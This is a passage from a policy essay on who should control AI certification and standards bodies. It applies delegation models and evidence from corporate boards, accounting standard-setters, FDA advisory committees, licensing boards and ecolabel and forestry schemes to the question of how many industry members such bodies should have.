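With *N* = 1, industry sends the same message whatever the truth, so the public learns nothing. With *N* = 2, the public's loss is 1/48 + *b*² if it keeps control, but only *b*² if industry decides. Larger values of *N* multiply the *b*² term under public control by even more. So in this model, whenever industry is trustworthy enough to give informative advice, the public does better by letting it decide. Dessein established the general result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002): the less informed party should hand over the decision unless the conflict of interest is large relative to its own uncertainty. Here the public does better by letting industry decide until *b* reaches 1/√12, or about 0.29. At *b* = 0.35, for example, guessing is better for the public than letting industry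 decide.

Dessein also found that it can be best to give the decision to an intermediary. When *b* = 0.27, industry's advice to the public is worthless, but a decision-maker with half that bias, such as a professor who does some consulting for developers, is close enough to industry to get a credible "low" or "high" from it. The public's expected loss is then 0.057, compared with 0.073 if industry decides and 0.083 if the public does. According to the abstract of Dessein's article, keeping a veto usually leaves the overseer worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against letting industry write a rule that an agency may only approve or reject.

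### What independent tests change

The case for industry control weakens quickly when the public has its own source of information. If *b* is 0.2, the average loss is 0.040 under industry control and 0.061 under public control with industry advice. Now suppose an independent evaluator can show whether the right strictness is above or below 0.5. The public then chooses 0.75 or 0.25, and its average loss falls to 1/48, or about 0.021. Industry's advice can't lower it further, because the range is now half as wide and industry can no longer credibly send two different messages. The loss under industry control is still 0.040, so public control is now better.

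Public control does better than industry control, even if the evaluator knows less than the developer, once the evaluator's tests narrow the answer to a range less than about 3.5 times as wide as industry's bias. At a bias of *b* = 0.1, the tests must show which third of the scale the answer lies in, which reduces the loss to 0.009, compared with 0.010 under industry control. The closer industry's interests are to the public's, the more precise the tests must be to justify overruling it.

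The public can also let industry decide within limits, which Harris and Raviv noted is what outsiders with no information of their own should do. In the worked case, the limit is a minimum strictness, and the best minimum equals *b*. At *b* = 0.35, the loss is 0.123 under industry control, 0.083 under control by an uninformed public, and 0.065 under industry control with a minimum of 0.35. Even in the case with an evaluator, at *b* = 0.2, industry control with a minimum has a loss of 0.019, slightly below the 0.021 under public control. Setting a good minimum takes no technical knowledge, but it requires a fair idea of how biased industry is.

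### What the model leaves out

In the model, a test that is too strict is as bad as one that is too loose by the same amount. For the most dangerous AI systems, most people would think the loose test is worse. If it is four times as bad, an uninformed public should choose a strictness of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Industry control is then better than control by an uninformed public only if *b* is below about 0.19, compared with 0.29 before.

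In the model, the public also knows the size of *b*, which never changes. In practice, a company may agree with the public about most dangers but disagree sharply about the one that would delay its next release. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that Dessein's result does not always hold when the conflict depends on what the expert knows. Advice may then be more informative, and either arrangement can be better.

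In a laboratory test of this theory, a "worker" knew which of four situations had arisen, and a "manager" had to choose one of three projects. In three situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each 80. Managers could ask for advice, or hand over the choice with or without restrictions. Workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it when they conflicted, but their advice was more informative than the simplest theoretical predictions. Managers often kept the decision, and how well interests were aligned had no consistent effect on whether they did. When they handed it over, they set tighter limits if conflict was more likely. The results suggest that the theory underrates advice, although a player in an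 experiment is under less pressure than an employee whose company has a product to release.

The expert in the model also does not choose what to study, but in Deimen and Szalay (2017) he does. An expert who will make the decision learns only what serves his own interest. If he must persuade someone else, he may gather information that is useful to both, because the other person discounts anything else. In the cases the paper identifies, taking the expert's advice works better than giving him control. This may be the most relevant objection to industry control, because AI developers choose which risks to investigate. A company that needs the votes of public members has a reason to study the dangers those members care about.

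Finally, the worked case has one expert, whose statements nobody can check. A real committee can hear rival companies, former employees and academics, and it can ask for logs and test results instead of opinions. A majority is also harder to reverse than a single decision, because industry members with a majority can choose the next chair.

### When insiders should run the board

Harris and Raviv extended this reasoning to company boards. In their model, the best size for a firm depends on two quantities. Insiders, who work for the firm, know the first and want the firm to be larger than is best for profits. Outside directors can learn the second, but only with effort. Whichever group controls the board can make the decision or pass it to the other, and each group tells the other only part of what it knows. The version published in 2008 concluded that shareholders are sometimes better off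 if insiders control the board.

The 2005 draft sets out when each group should control the board. It defines the importance of a group's knowledge as the amount of uncertainty that knowledge resolves. Outsiders should have control if the two groups' knowledge is about equally important, provided that learning isn't too costly for the outsiders. They should usually also have control if the insiders' bias outweighs the importance of either group's knowledge. The clearest case for insider control requires the insiders' knowledge to be more than six times as important as the outsiders' and to outweigh the insiders' bias.

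AI developers might meet that condition on some questions, such as how to draw out a model's full abilities in a test. They are unlikely to meet it on how much risk the public should accept, or on how a failure would affect a hospital. A body could therefore give industry control of a technical committee but limit it to a minority of seats on the board that sets the thresholds.

Control also affects how hard outsiders study. Insiders who are in charge never delegate a decision to uninformed outsiders, so outsiders who want a say have a reason to learn. If outsiders are in charge, they can decide without being informed, and they sometimes learn too little. Adding more of them doesn't necessarily help, because each expects the others to study. The same could happen on an AI committee with a large public majority.

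Unlike the outside directors in the company model, who own shares and so gain when the board decides well, public members of an AI body usually gain no more from a good standard than everyone else does. A majority of the seats would not give them much control over the result unless they were paid for their time or had staff to study the evidence.

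## What do studies of boards and expert committees find?

Harris and Raviv's model implies that outside directors help some companies and hurt others, depending on how much the outsiders can learn. Researchers can test this on company boards because listed companies publish their directors' names and their profits. Standards bodies and expert committees have no equivalent of profit, so researchers measure narrower outcomes, such as how members voted or what kind of rule they proposed.

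The simplest method is to compare companies that have many independent directors with companies that have few. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) did this for large American companies over many years, measuring independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of company insiders. Companies with more independent boards did not perform better than the others. But the paper also found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If a company in trouble brings in outsiders and they rescue it, it may end up looking average, as if they had had no effect. The result is evidence against a large, general benefit from independence, but it can't show what a particular company would gain or lose by changing its board.

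### A law that forced companies to change their boards

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors. The main stock exchanges then required an independent majority on the whole board. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards whether or not they were doing well. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate how outside directors affect a company. They predicted the change in each company's share of outside directors from whether it already met the audit committee rule in 2000, then tested whether the predicted change explained the company's later results. This method removes most of the influence of board changes that companies chose for their own reasons.

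The 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. About 36% did not meet the rule in 2000, and these companies raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the rest. Across all companies, Duchin and colleagues found no clear effect on performance. They then sorted companies by how hard they were for outsiders to understand, using an index that combined the number of stock analysts who followed a company, the size of the errors in the analysts' profit forecasts, and how much the analysts disagreed.

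| How hard the company is for outsiders to understand | Change in annual return on assets | Change in market value relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2.9 percentage points | +19% |
| Hard | −3.9 percentage points | −31% |

The draft estimated the effects of a rise of ten percentage points in the share of outside directors, and they were small for companies that were neither especially easy nor especially hard to learn about. Both the draft and the published article concluded that outside directors help a company if they can easily learn about it and harm it if they can't.

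This is the closest any of the studies here comes to isolating cause, but it assumes that failing the audit committee rule affected a company's results only by changing its board. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the oversight of accounting and the rules for auditors, and companies with weak audit committees may have felt those changes more. Some of the estimates are also too large to take literally, though their direction is more believable. In the draft, moving control from insiders to outsiders at a company that is hard to understand lowers its return on assets by 17 percentage points, when the average company's return was about 15%.

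It is also unclear how much some boards changed. According to *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), some companies complied without replacing anyone, because the new definition of independence let them reclassify existing directors. An AI body could similarly raise its count of public members by redefining the term.

Before the law, companies seem to have considered how hard it was for outsiders to understand their business. In 1996 the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies that were easy to understand than at those that were hard to understand. By 2005 the gap had shrunk to 2.0 points, which Duchin and colleagues attributed to pressure to comply. A single quota for every AI committee could similarly push committees toward the same share of outsiders, regardless of how much outsiders can learn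 about each committee's work.

Outsiders may also do some parts of the job better than others. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) looked at boards where most of the independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards overpaid executives less and tied the chief executive's job more closely to the company's results, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the boards gave weaker strategic advice. Companies choose who sits on which committee, so the study can't rule out other explanations. An AI certifier needs good monitoring more than good business advice, so this result is mildly encouraging about outsiders.

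### Bankers and accounting standards

The closest evidence that the choice of members changes the rules comes from accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes American accounting standards under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) compared the careers of all 39 people who served on the board between 1973 and 2007 with 149 draft standards from those years.

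Accountants want figures to be reliable, meaning that different people would arrive at the same number, and relevant, meaning that the number helps an investor make decisions. These aims often conflict. A company can record a building at the price it paid, which anyone can check but which may be decades out of date, or at an estimate of its current value, called fair value, which is more useful but easier to manipulate.

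Allen and Ramanna assessed each draft using 908 letters that the largest audit firms had sent to the FASB, so that they would not have to rely on their own opinion. They scored each letter from 0 to 1 by where it first mentioned a loss of reliability, with earlier mentions scoring higher. A warning at the hundredth word of a 1,000-word letter would score 0.9, and a letter with no warning would score 0. They scored remarks about increased relevance in the same way.

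When more of the board's members came from investment banking or investment management, auditors saw the drafts as less reliable and more relevant. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of such members was associated with a rise of about 74% in the average score for lost reliability and about 73% in the score for added relevance, partly because these members tended to propose fair value methods. Former auditors held about 40% of the seats. Allen and Ramanna expected them to favour reliability, because it protects audit firms from lawsuits, but found no clear effect. That result is fragile, since excluding either of two particular members made the expected effect appear in some tests.

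Auditors considered drafts less reliable when they came from longer-serving boards, as Stigler's theory might suggest, and more reliable when they came from boards with more donors to the Democratic Party. When Allen and Ramanna tested all the characteristics together, only the result for finance remained.

The main weakness is that the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one. Nobody from finance sat on the board until about the mid-1990s, and by 2007 members from finance held just under 30% of the seats, or about two of seven. As Allen and Ramanna acknowledge, the growth of the financial sector over those decades could have brought both the new members and the new standards. They checked the finance result by leaving out each member in turn, by giving the chair double weight, and by having two experienced assistants who did not know the study's purpose rate the drafts.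 The result held up every time, but these checks cannot separate the members' own influence from the forces that put them on the board.

The change in priorities that Allen and Ramanna found isn't necessarily capture, since investors may well have preferred the more relevant figures. AI tests involve a similar trade-off. A fixed set of questions gives the same score whoever runs it, while an open-ended attempt to make a model misbehave may reflect the real danger better but depends more on who is trying. Both are reasonable choices, and committee members' previous careers may influence which one they make even if nobody asks for a favour.

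### Ties to one company and ties to several

In both drug regulation and AI certification, the specialists who know most about a product have often taken money from the company that makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective. The votes are advisory, but Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that 88% of the agency's actions matched them between 2010 and 2021. Some of that agreement would occur even if the votes had no influence, because the agency and its advisers read the same evidence.

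Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict of interest. Committee members stood aside because of a conflict in only about 1% of cases. None of these voters was a drug company employee, since the industry's representative on a committee has no vote.

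Lurie and colleagues could study the votes at 76 meetings, but only 23 had both a split vote and a voter with a tie to industry. In those 23, people with a tie of any kind were about 10% more likely than others to vote for the drug. Removing everyone with a tie would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the outcome of any vote.

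Strangely, people with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to support the drug, while ties to its own maker made no significant difference. Lurie and colleagues offered three explanations. They had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the maker, too few to detect much. The FDA may also have screened out people with the strongest ties to the maker. People who take money from any drug company may also think better of the industry.

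A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), found a different result for ties to competitors. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. The last column of the table converts the odds into percentages for a hypothetical case in which 60% of members without ties vote for the drug.

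| Member's financial tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with no tie | Share who vote for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned part of the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were more likely to vote in its favour, if they had no such tie to another company. Members who took fees from both the sponsor and another company were less likely to support the sponsor than members who took none.

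At the typical meeting, about 13% of members had conflicts. If all of them had ties to the sponsor alone, the share of votes for the drug in the invented case would rise by only about one percentage point. This is why individual members can be biased even though Lurie and colleagues found that no outcome changed. Bias can change the outcome when a vote is close and many members have conflicts. At a 2005 meeting about three painkillers, which fell outside their study, 93% of the votes from people who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes from people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended removing two of the three drugs from the market.

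Pham-Kanter's study does not establish cause either. She told Relias Media that people with ties to several companies might depend less on any one of them, or might have differed from other people to begin with, perhaps by being more expert or more sceptical. If they differed to begin with, telling a biased adviser to take money from a second company won't remove the bias. She also warned that doctors worried about scrutiny might take on extra ties to look impartial.

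Some researchers doubt that the ties do any harm. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a study in which James Cooper and Joseph Golec compared committee recommendations with what they considered objective criteria. When a committee with conflicted members recommended a drug, its decision was more likely to meet the criteria. They concluded that strict conflict rules may keep highly qualified people off the committees. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) contrasts their paper with several recent ones that reached the opposite conclusion, including Pham-Kanter's. The two results are compatible, because a consultant may lean towards the sponsor and also know more about the drug than anyone else on the committee. The committee can use that knowledge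 as long as the other members hold most of the votes.

### Boards run by the trade they license

American states leave the licensing of doctors, dentists, hairdressers and many other workers to boards. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, read the state laws behind all 1,790 such boards. For 1,515 of them, or 85%, the law requires most members to hold a current licence in an occupation the board regulates. About 78% of the boards can write rules themselves.

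Allensworth believes that insiders control even more boards in practice, because seats for outsiders stay empty, outsiders miss meetings, and some boards do not let them vote. Her figure would be higher still if it included private bodies such as bar associations. She also excluded certification schemes, in which anyone may do the work but only approved people may call themselves certified. Most AI certificates today are voluntary and resemble these schemes, so her boards are a better comparison for a body whose approval a developer needs before releasing a model.

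Some boards count as insider-controlled only because several trades together hold a majority. A board might license both physicians and chiropractors, who compete with each other and may not vote together. Developers and the auditors they pay could be in a similar position on an AI certification body.

Allensworth counted seats and did not measure whether boards with more insiders made worse decisions. Because the law puts insiders in control of 85% of the boards, there are few others to compare them with. Estimates that licensing costs American consumers more than $100 billion a year cover all of licensing, and nobody can say how much of that cost is due to who sits on the boards. Even so, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision against North Carolina's dental board made board membership a legal problem for the states.

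The main source on conduct is a later book, *The Licensing Racket*, for which Allensworth spent four years on interviews. Steven Teles, who co-wrote *The Captured Economy*, endorsed the book and took from it that boards are much better at keeping people out of a profession than at protecting the public from those already in it. He singled out its account of the medical boards' part in the opioid crisis. Freakonomics similarly concluded from the book that boards help too many bad practitioners keep working. Capture theory predicts this pattern of strict rules for newcomers and mild ones for existing practitioners. Interviews can show how the pattern arises, but not how often it occurs or whether public board members would have prevented it.

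*A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020), from the Center for the Study of Economic Liberty, scores state cosmetology boards by how far licence holders and representatives of cosmetology schools control them. Schools have an interest in long training requirements. But an index of seats measures only the opportunity for capture, which falls well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

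### Do public members change what a board does?

The best available test comes from medicine. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) used data on 65 state medical boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. It measured the number of disciplinary actions per 1,000 licensed doctors and compared each board with itself at different dates, so permanent differences between states could not distort the result.

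Law and Hansen found that having a higher share of members who weren't doctors had no detectable effect on how much medical boards disciplined doctors. Boards disciplined more doctors if they had more members, had more staff, or could act without consulting other parts of the state government. A board full of doctors could still be independent in this last sense, which means independence from politicians, not from doctors. Law and Hansen see this as support for theories in which professionals with a reputation to protect enforce rules well if politicians leave them alone.

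Law and Hansen's finding that public members had no effect is limited evidence, because they had only four years of data for each board, with gaps. Comparing each board with itself over time also reveals little if its membership changes slowly. And more discipline is not always better, since the count doesn't show whether a board punished the right doctors. Still, their design is stronger than a simple comparison of states, and it did find an effect for staff.

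In the mid-1960s, medical boards disciplined about 0.06% of doctors a year. The rate rose eightfold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, a period in which boards also began to include members from outside medicine. Comparing rates before and after that change would not show whether the public members caused the increase, because the boards also gained money, staff and control of their own resources, while lawsuits and press criticism of doctors increased.

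*Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999), a study of legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, concluded that adding citizen members might make boards more acceptable to the public, but that the change was cosmetic and unlikely to guarantee decisions in the public interest. Three states are too few to settle the question, but there are at least three plausible reasons why public seats might have little effect.

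Board seats reserved for the public sometimes go unfilled. The Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* describes this problem in one state. The industry can also control who is eligible for a seat. Slivinski's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* reports that dozens of states have laws requiring the governor to choose some board members from a list drawn up by the profession's own association. Both sources come from advocacy groups that want less licensing, but anyone can check whether a state's law contains this requirement.

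Third, a public member's own organisation may depend on the industry. FDA committees usually include one patient representative and one consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced the groups these representatives belonged to at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the two was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under discussion. On the committee for nervous system drugs, the consumer representative had a tie to a group with drug company money at 89% of meetings.

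The committee often did not disclose these ties at the meeting, and even when it did, the public had no easy way of finding out who funded the group. Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as free of drug money whenever they couldn't find its donors, so the true figures are probably higher. They did not study votes, and a patient with a rare disease may want a drug approved regardless of who funds the patients' association. Still, their result suggests that counting the seats held by public representatives may overstate a committee's independence from industry. Ayres and Braithwaite feared that a company might win over the public's representative, and here drug companies had often funded the representative's organisation before the meeting.

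### How members got their seats

None of these studies assigned members at random, and the way members were chosen could bias the results in either direction. The FDA removes some people with the strongest ties before they vote, so the small effects Lurie and colleagues found may understate what would happen on an AI panel that did no screening. On licensing boards, the bias could go the other way. In 2020, Arizona added public members to several boards that the Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group that favours such reforms, calls particularly troublesome. If those boards continue to perform worse than others, a comparison that ignores their earlier performance will make the new members appear responsible for problems that existed before they arrived.

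The FASB evidence is hard to interpret because the industry's growing importance may have changed both the board's membership and its decisions. Similarly, a government that wanted strict AI standards might set up a body with few industry members, which then wrote strict standards. In that case, replacing one of the body's public members with a developer's engineer might change very little.

Duchin and colleagues avoided most of this by using a law that required some companies, but not others, to change their boards. Law and Hansen avoided part of it by following the same boards over time. These results deserve more weight than the rest, but they concern company profits and the regulation of doctors. None of the research covers a committee that judges AI models.

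### Committees that face hard technical questions

Frontier AI developers are close to the extreme among the hard-to-understand companies that Duchin and colleagues describe. Outsiders can't see the training data or unreleased models unless the developer lets them, and the product changes every few months. If the evidence on companies also applies to AI bodies, adding public members without giving them access and staff could make decisions worse. Law and Hansen's finding about staff supports funding investigators before extra seats.

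The accounting evidence is a reason to consider which kinds of expert a body appoints, as well as how many come from industry. A committee of ten machine learning researchers could all prefer the tests that researchers like, even if no developer paid any of them. Adding people from security testing, medicine or insurance would bring in other priorities, which an industry quota alone would not do.

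Pham-Kanter's results support a rule that a member with a tie to only one developer should not vote on that developer's model. They do not show that consultants who work for every developer are neutral on AI standards. A drug committee judges one company's product, so a member's ties to its rivals may offset a tie to the sponsor. A standard applies to all developers at once, so if it would cost each of them money, a member's ties to five developers all give that member a reason to oppose it.

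Such a consultant may therefore be a reasonable judge of one company's model but a poor choice to write the standard for all of them. The FDA lets the industry's representative speak but not vote. The same arrangement would let a standards committee hear from such consultants without giving them control, but it would not solve the problem if nobody else on the committee could tell whether they were right.

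A new AI body could produce better evidence than any of these studies. It could draw the panel for each routine case by lot from a pool of qualified people with different backgrounds and industry ties, and publish the votes. After a few hundred cases, researchers could compare panels whose membership differed only by chance.

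## Do standards set by industry differ from those set by mixed bodies?

Trade associations, campaign groups and governments all write rules for environmental labels on similar products, so bodies under different control can be compared. Who controls a body can affect how strict its rules are, which subjects they cover and how long they take to write, and a body may do well on one of these and badly on another.

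Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2020), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, asked whether a label's sponsor predicts the strength of its rules. From a large directory, they selected 352 labels from members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The managers of 189 of these labels gave complete answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Industry associations sponsored 41 of the 189, governments sponsored 31, and independent organisations, such as environmental groups and standards bodies with no industry affiliation, sponsored the other 117.

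| Rule | Industry labels | Government labels | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply specific data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| The sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Companies must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| Outside auditors make continuing checks | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| An outside body certifies the product | 54% | 55% | 68% |
| Companies report how they correct failures | 68% | 65% | 80% |
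| Assessments or audit reports are public | 24% | 36% | 38% |

These percentages add up to an average of 3.8 of the seven rules for industry labels, 4.5 for government labels and 4.6 for independent labels. Industry labels were less likely than independent ones to have rules on impact assessment, improvement over time, outside audits and outside certification, and all four differences were statistically significant. Only the rule on the supply of data was more common in industry labels, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Darnall and colleagues describe government labels as closer in form to industry labels, but on this simple count they are closer to independent ones.

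The pattern fits the sponsors' incentives. Companies fund their trade association and would have to pay for any improvement, and shoppers can rarely tell how demanding a label is. An environmental group may lose donors if its label turns out to be empty. Officials are in between, since they want both environmental results and many companies to join.

Industry labels made up about 30% of the eligible labels but only 22% of those that answered the survey. Darnall and colleagues suspect that managers with weak rules were less willing to describe them, which would mean that the true gap is wider. That is plausible, but they could not check it.

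A bigger problem is that the questions covered whether a rule existed but not how strict it was. A label that requires a 1% cut in pollution scores the same as one that requires 50%. ISO/IEC 42001, with its yearly audits, would score well although it sets no score that a model must reach. The independent group also probably includes both bodies that exclude companies and bodies that give them some of the seats. The study is therefore evidence against industry control, but it can't show whether a minority of industry members weakens the rules.

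The pattern does not hold everywhere either. *Noisy Ecolabels and the Provision of Public Goods*, a study of 51 agricultural labels, found that industry sponsorship did not tend to go with laxer rules, although wider outside involvement went with more emphasis on public benefits.

Research on technical standards gives some support to the idea that a body is more lenient towards the people it serves. A standards body may ask a technology's owner for concessions, such as free use of a patent, in return for endorsing the technology. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) found that bodies oriented towards technology owners required fewer concessions, and that standards from friendlier bodies tended to be of higher quality. Under the theory the paper tested, this is because owners choose their body, and an owner with a strong product can persuade users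 with an easy endorsement, while an owner with a weak one needs a tougher body's approval. Similarly, an AI developer with a good reputation might choose a lenient certifier, so the certifier's clients could look safe even if it had done little to make them so.

### Two forestry schemes

Forestry has the best-known pair of rival schemes. Environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) soon afterwards as a programme for its own members.

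National FSC standards turn its global principles into detailed requirements. The standard for Guyana has 10 principles, 70 criteria and 213 indicators, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *‘Iwokrama’ retains coveted Forest Stewardship Council Certification for forest management* (2026). Auditors who visited the Iwokrama forest in October 2025 recorded three observations and one minor failure, and it kept its certificate. It could have lost the certificate if they had found serious failures or enough minor ones. SFI has one standard for managing forests and another for sourcing fibre, which covers wood that mills buy from uncertified land. The number of indicators shows how detailed a standard is, but not how much a forester must change to meet it.

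SFI has attracted companies easily, partly because it began with the industry's own members. SFI (2026) reports more than 150 million hectares certified to its forest management standard in the United States and Canada, roughly as much forest as FSC has certified worldwide in recent years. But certified area measures membership, and some of these forests may have met the rules before anyone audited them.

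The two schemes are now run more alike. SFI became a separate non-profit organisation, its certificates now depend on outside audits as FSC's do, and in January 2026 the head of the Arbor Day Foundation, a tree-planting charity, chaired its board. Both schemes appear in MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a review of 40 international bodies that companies and campaign groups govern together. SFI is therefore no longer a clear example of industry control, and comparing the two schemes today would understate the difference industry control made at the start.

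It is harder to say whether the rules have also converged. When schemes compete, the industry scheme has to tighten its rules if buyers trust the stricter label more, and the stricter scheme has a reason to loosen its rules if too many landowners choose the cheaper one. Schemes with similar boards and audits can still set quite different limits on, say, the size of a clear-cut.

The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises SFI among other national schemes, kept a stronger industry presence. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center's *The New Regulators* (2017) classed PEFC as one of three mixed bodies with at least four industry representatives for each representative of any other group, and found no voting rule that made up for it. In 2026 Friends of the Earth complained to Britain's advertising regulator about PEFC's sustainability claims, after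 its research found that timber certified under a Malaysian scheme endorsed by PEFC could still be linked to deforestation and violations of Indigenous rights. PEFC agreed to revise the claims, as Speare-Cole reported in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* (2026). The case is about advertising and the research came from campaigners, so it is weak evidence of how PEFC timber compares with FSC's.

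### How a chamber vote works

FSC's members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from the global North and South, however many members each has. Under *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion passes if it wins a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all the votes. Abstentions don't count for or against a motion, but they count towards the quorum, which is more than half of each chamber's voting power.

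Suppose that FSC had 320 members, all of them organisations, and that everyone voted on a motion to ban a pesticide.

| Chamber | Northern members in favour | Southern members in favour | Weighted vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 40 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 60% |
| Environmental | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Social | 32 of 40 | 48 of 60 | 80% |

The average vote in favour across the three chambers is about 77%, so the ban passes. It passes even though 64 of the 120 members in the economic chamber voted against it, because the 20 southern companies together carry as much weight as the 100 northern ones.

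If four southern companies changed their minds, southern support in the economic chamber would fall to 12 of 20, or 60%, and the chamber's weighted vote would fall to exactly 50%, which is not a majority. The ban would fail, although 222 of the 320 members would still want it and the overall vote would be 73%. A motion with 60% support in each of the three chambers would also fail, because it would fall short of two-thirds overall.

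Industry's chamber has only a third of the votes, but it can veto any motion, as can the other two chambers. Weakening or strengthening the rules therefore requires the support of both companies and environmental groups, so the veto protects whatever rules are already in place.

FSC also limits changes to the wording of motions. At its 2025 assembly, each chamber could select at most one motion for amendment, and the request needed signatures from ten members of each chamber attending in person. Members therefore voted on most motions as drafted. This gives drafters some of the power that Romer and Rosenthal described, although members could negotiate over the text in the months before the meeting. The rules in FSC (2025) also let one member cast proxy votes for up to five organisations and any number of individuals, which helps well-organised groups. Once a motion passes, the board can't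 modify it.

Members voted on 42 motions at that assembly, by FSC's count. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists one to change the weights of individual and organisational members and another to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. With four equal chambers, industry's share of the votes would fall from a third to a quarter, but industry would keep its veto as long as every chamber had to agree.

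### Why companies can prevail on a mixed board

Judging by seat counts alone, industry does not appear to dominate most mixed bodies. In 2017, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center could compare the membership of 43 boards. Campaign and other civil society groups were the largest bloc on 18, industry on 16, and the two were equal on seven.

MSI Integrity, a non-profit organisation, concluded in 2020 that mixed bodies entrench corporate power and do not hold companies to account. It drew on ten years of work, including interviews with hundreds of participants and more than 1,500 pages of procedures. Campaign groups on the boards needed the companies' support for any important decision. The groups had less money and fewer technical staff than the companies, and they spent much of what they had on meetings. Companies could delay reforms they disliked, and some left after a board found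 them in breach. Only 13% of the boards included anyone from the populations that the bodies were meant to protect, such as farm workers, and none had a majority of such members.

One would expect these weaknesses from the earlier work on information and attendance, and they do not depend on how many seats industry has. MSI Integrity also found them in the content of the standards, where wording was vague, important requirements were optional, and some rules were weaker than international human rights norms.

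The effect on which topics a standard covers may matter more, because outsiders are less likely to notice it. MSI Integrity examined eight prominent bodies that set rules for supply chains. More than half mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Only two explicitly recognised that big brands need to buy responsibly, although brands' demands for low prices and fast delivery are one cause of bad conditions in factories. A standard can be strict with the farm or factory but omit the company that buys the goods. An AI standard might similarly set strict rules for how a hospital uses a model but none for how the developer trained it.

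In the technology industry, the Global Network Initiative brings together companies, human rights groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy online. Its assessments cover how companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance, but not content moderation or what the companies do with their customers' data. Bennett Freeman, who co-founded the initiative and sat on its board for years, acknowledged these limits in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. Companies and human rights groups can agree to resist government demands, but they are more likely to disagree about the topics left out.

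However, MSI Integrity did not compare mixed bodies with similar bodies run by industry alone, so its evidence can't show that mixed boards made no difference. It also found that, in the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest bodies had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect. Without such measurements, it is hard to prove success or failure.

### Would companies join a body that kept them out?

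The usual defence of mixed boards is that companies would ignore a voluntary body in which they had no say. Freeman made a related point in his reply to MSI Integrity. The bodies he had helped to create, he wrote, were a first baseline for cases in which governments could not or would not act, and nobody intended them to replace the law. Campaigners were choosing between an imperfect agreement and no agreement.

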